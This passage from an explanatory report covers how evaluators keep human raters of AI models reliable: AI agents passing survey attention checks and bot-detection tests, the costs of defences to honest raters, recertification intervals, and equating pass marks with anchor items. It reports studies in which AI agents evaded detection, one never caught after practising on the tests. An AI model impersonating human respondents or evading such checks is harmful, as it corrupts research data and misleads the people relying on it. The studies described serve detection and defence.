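Researchers also worry about AI agents that complete a whole survey without human help. Most surveys include attention checks. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch people who weren't concentrating, and language models can follow complex instructions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed both attention checks and tests meant to detect AI. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small, freely available models through a survey 600 times in total, and the models passed every attention check built into its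 pages.

These experiments show what agents can do, not how often people use them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a letter, which PNAS rejected, that Westwood's warnings are overstated. One of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas three chatbots the researchers tested beat humans on nearly all measures of quality, so the researchers concluded that the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

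Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used a more open method. They chose five tests that people rarely failed and commercial AI agents often did, then tried them on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, it was 2.4%, not significantly different from Prolific's figure. Some of the respondents who failed online could have been people who looked things up or pasted text. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes a researcher, Litman, who found that respondents who looked like bots were often people abroad with little English.

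Six agents built by people who had not seen the survey failed every time, but one whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them was never caught. Zhang and colleagues doubt anyone would use it for profit, because completing a survey cost $6.23 and paid only $1. This is less reassuring for expert tiers, because experts can earn much more. GPQA's experts earned almost $100 an hour, and at that rate the eight minutes or so that people took to complete the survey would pay over $13.

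### What the defences cost honest raters

| Defence | What it can stop | What it can miss | Cost to honest raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Invented people and some sold accounts | Owners who hand their work to someone else | Sharing personal documents, and exclusion if they lack the right ones |
| Live interview | People who can't discuss their supposed field | Deepfakes, and a change of person later | Time, and a disadvantage for nervous speakers |
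| Supervised exam | Chatbots and stand-ins on the day | Anything that happens afterwards | Travel, fees and fixed dates |
| Monitoring software | Some AI use during ordinary work | Help the software can't see | Loss of privacy, and false accusations |

Strict checks can deter honest specialists. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who found a Mercor job on LinkedIn. She thought it was a scam when she had to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI, and she closed the page. She went back weeks later because she was still unemployed. The job required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. An honest specialist with other offers might not have gone back, while someone who makes a living from fake accounts probably would have.

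Some defences against spam exclude people because of where they live. Landymore reports that Scale's memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule would exclude even a careful Kenyan pharmacist because of other people's spam.

When cheating is rare, even accurate tests can produce a large share of false accusations. Suppose a company has 1,000 raters, of whom 50 have handed their work to an AI agent. If its tests catch all 50 but also flag 2.4% of honest people, the rate Zhang and colleagues found, the company will accuse about 23 honest raters, nearly a third of everyone it accuses. The instructions Cox obtained told reviewers not to explain why they suspected AI, since that would help people hide it. This is a sensible defence, but it gives honest raters little chance to answer the charge.

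Asking people not to use AI costs less. In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked some workers not to use it and showed them the text as an image, which made copying harder. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. But among the summaries that seemed human-written, those from workers who were asked directly kept fewer of the important keywords. The request may have made honest work worse, or the other group's seemingly human summaries may have included more undetected AI text, which tended to keep more keywords. Showing the text as an image would also be less effective now that many chatbots can read images.

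An evaluator could reasonably use a supervised exam for the expert tier, where a mistake matters most, and lighter checks for the other tiers. It could also pay raters for the time these checks take.

### Why a placement goes out of date

A rater might have earned an expert placement last year by catching a model's answer that had arthritis patients taking methotrexate every day instead of every week. This year's model might produce an answer with the right weekly dose and a check for drug interactions, but no mention of the patient's failing kidneys. The same rater may miss that mistake, even though their licence is still valid and their old test score is still high.

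Raters also change: some learn from their mistakes, while others get tired or bored. Even some of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters lost their status from one year to the next. A track record can be slow to show a decline. If a rater is right 90% of the time for ten months and 70% for the next two, with the same amount of work each month, the yearly average is still 87%. An evaluator should therefore look at recent results separately, even though luck affects them more.

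Many raters leave before they have much of a record. 科技迷M reports that Katya's project stopped two days after she started and that a manager later cancelled it. Her next task was to assess conversations in which many users seemed to be practising English. This was a different area, so success on the first project would have been weak evidence of how she would do on this one.

Test items also lose their value if they leak. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open, including confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. An answer key stored the same way could spread just as easily. The one undetected agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how much such a leak could matter.

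### How often other professions recertify

Other professions recheck their members at intervals from six months to ten years, and there is little evidence for any particular interval. International aviation standards call for airline pilots' skills to be checked twice a year. The American Heart Association's basic life support certificates last two years. Doctors in the United Kingdom normally revalidate every five years, mostly on the basis of annual appraisals. American specialists in internal medicine can sit an exam every ten years, or answer 30 questions a quarter and pass or fail after five years.

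The case for frequent checks is strongest in resuscitation, where studies have found that skills fade within months of training, well before the two-year certificate expires. In aviation, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Rating is mostly mental work, so raters' skills may fade too, but a study of 16 pilots is weak evidence for that.

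American internists who certified before 1990 never had to recertify, but later ones had to do so every ten years, so researchers could compare the two groups. In 2014 Gray and colleagues found that the requirement made no difference to the growth in avoidable hospital admissions, although costs grew slightly more slowly with it. Hayes and colleagues found no difference between the groups on ten measures of care. These studies compare recertification with none, so they can't show whether recertifying every five years is better than every ten.

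Retesting at fixed intervals makes less sense for raters, because a new model can suddenly change the task. An evaluator could instead retest raters whenever it starts using a new model, and give them a few hidden test items each week in between. This would resemble the internists' quarterly questions, except that raters wouldn't know which items counted.

### Keeping the pass mark fixed with anchor items

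Retesting creates a new problem because the new test may be harder than the old one. Suppose raters in January had to judge 80% of one model's replies correctly to join the expert tier. In June, the evaluator builds a test from a new model's replies, and scores fall. The June raters could be weaker, or the new replies could be harder to judge.

To find out which, the evaluator can include some of the January replies in the June test. These are anchor items, and testing specialists call the adjustment that they make possible equating. Suppose these are the average scores:

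| | Anchor items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| January raters | 75% | 75% |
| June raters | 70% | 60% |

The June raters did slightly worse on the anchors, so they are a little weaker. But they also did much worse on the new replies than on the anchors, so the new replies are harder. Under the Rasch model described earlier, a harder set of items divides everyone's odds of being right by the same amount. The evaluator can therefore convert the pass mark in three steps:

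1. Work out the June raters' odds of being right: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 on the anchors and 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50 on the new replies.
2. Divide the second by the first: 1.50 / 2.33 = 0.643.
3. Multiply the odds at the old pass mark by this ratio. An 80% score means odds of 4, and 4 × 0.643 = 2.57, which is a score of 2.57 / 3.57 = 72%.

A score of 72% on the new replies therefore represents about the same skill as 80% on the old ones. If the evaluator had left the pass mark at 80%, raters would have needed the skill to score 86% on January's replies. Working from group averages is a shortcut, and with real data the evaluator would estimate each item's difficulty.

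The anchors have to stay secret. If they had leaked and the June raters had scored 80% on them instead of 70%, the same calculation would have made the new replies look even harder and lowered the pass mark to 60%. A leak could let weak raters into the tier without their doing any better on the new replies. An evaluator should drop any anchor that suddenly becomes much easier than the others, or whose answer has changed because of new medical guidance. A common rule of thumb is to make anchors at least a fifth of the test. They should also cover the same topics as the rest of it.

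Equating also assumes that both tests measure the same skill. If the old model got doses wrong and the new one invents citations, a rater who is good at catching wrong doses may be poor at catching invented citations. The evaluator can check whether the people who do best on the anchors also do best on the new replies. If they don't, converting the pass mark won't make the two tiers equivalent.

Even raters in a correctly equated tier may not be skilled enough to judge the new model. A rater who just passes in June would misjudge 28% of the new replies, compared with 20% of the old ones in January. The 72% pass mark suits an evaluator who wants to compare how the two models affect equally skilled people. An evaluator who needs people to catch the new model's mistakes might keep the mark at 80% and accept a smaller expert tier.
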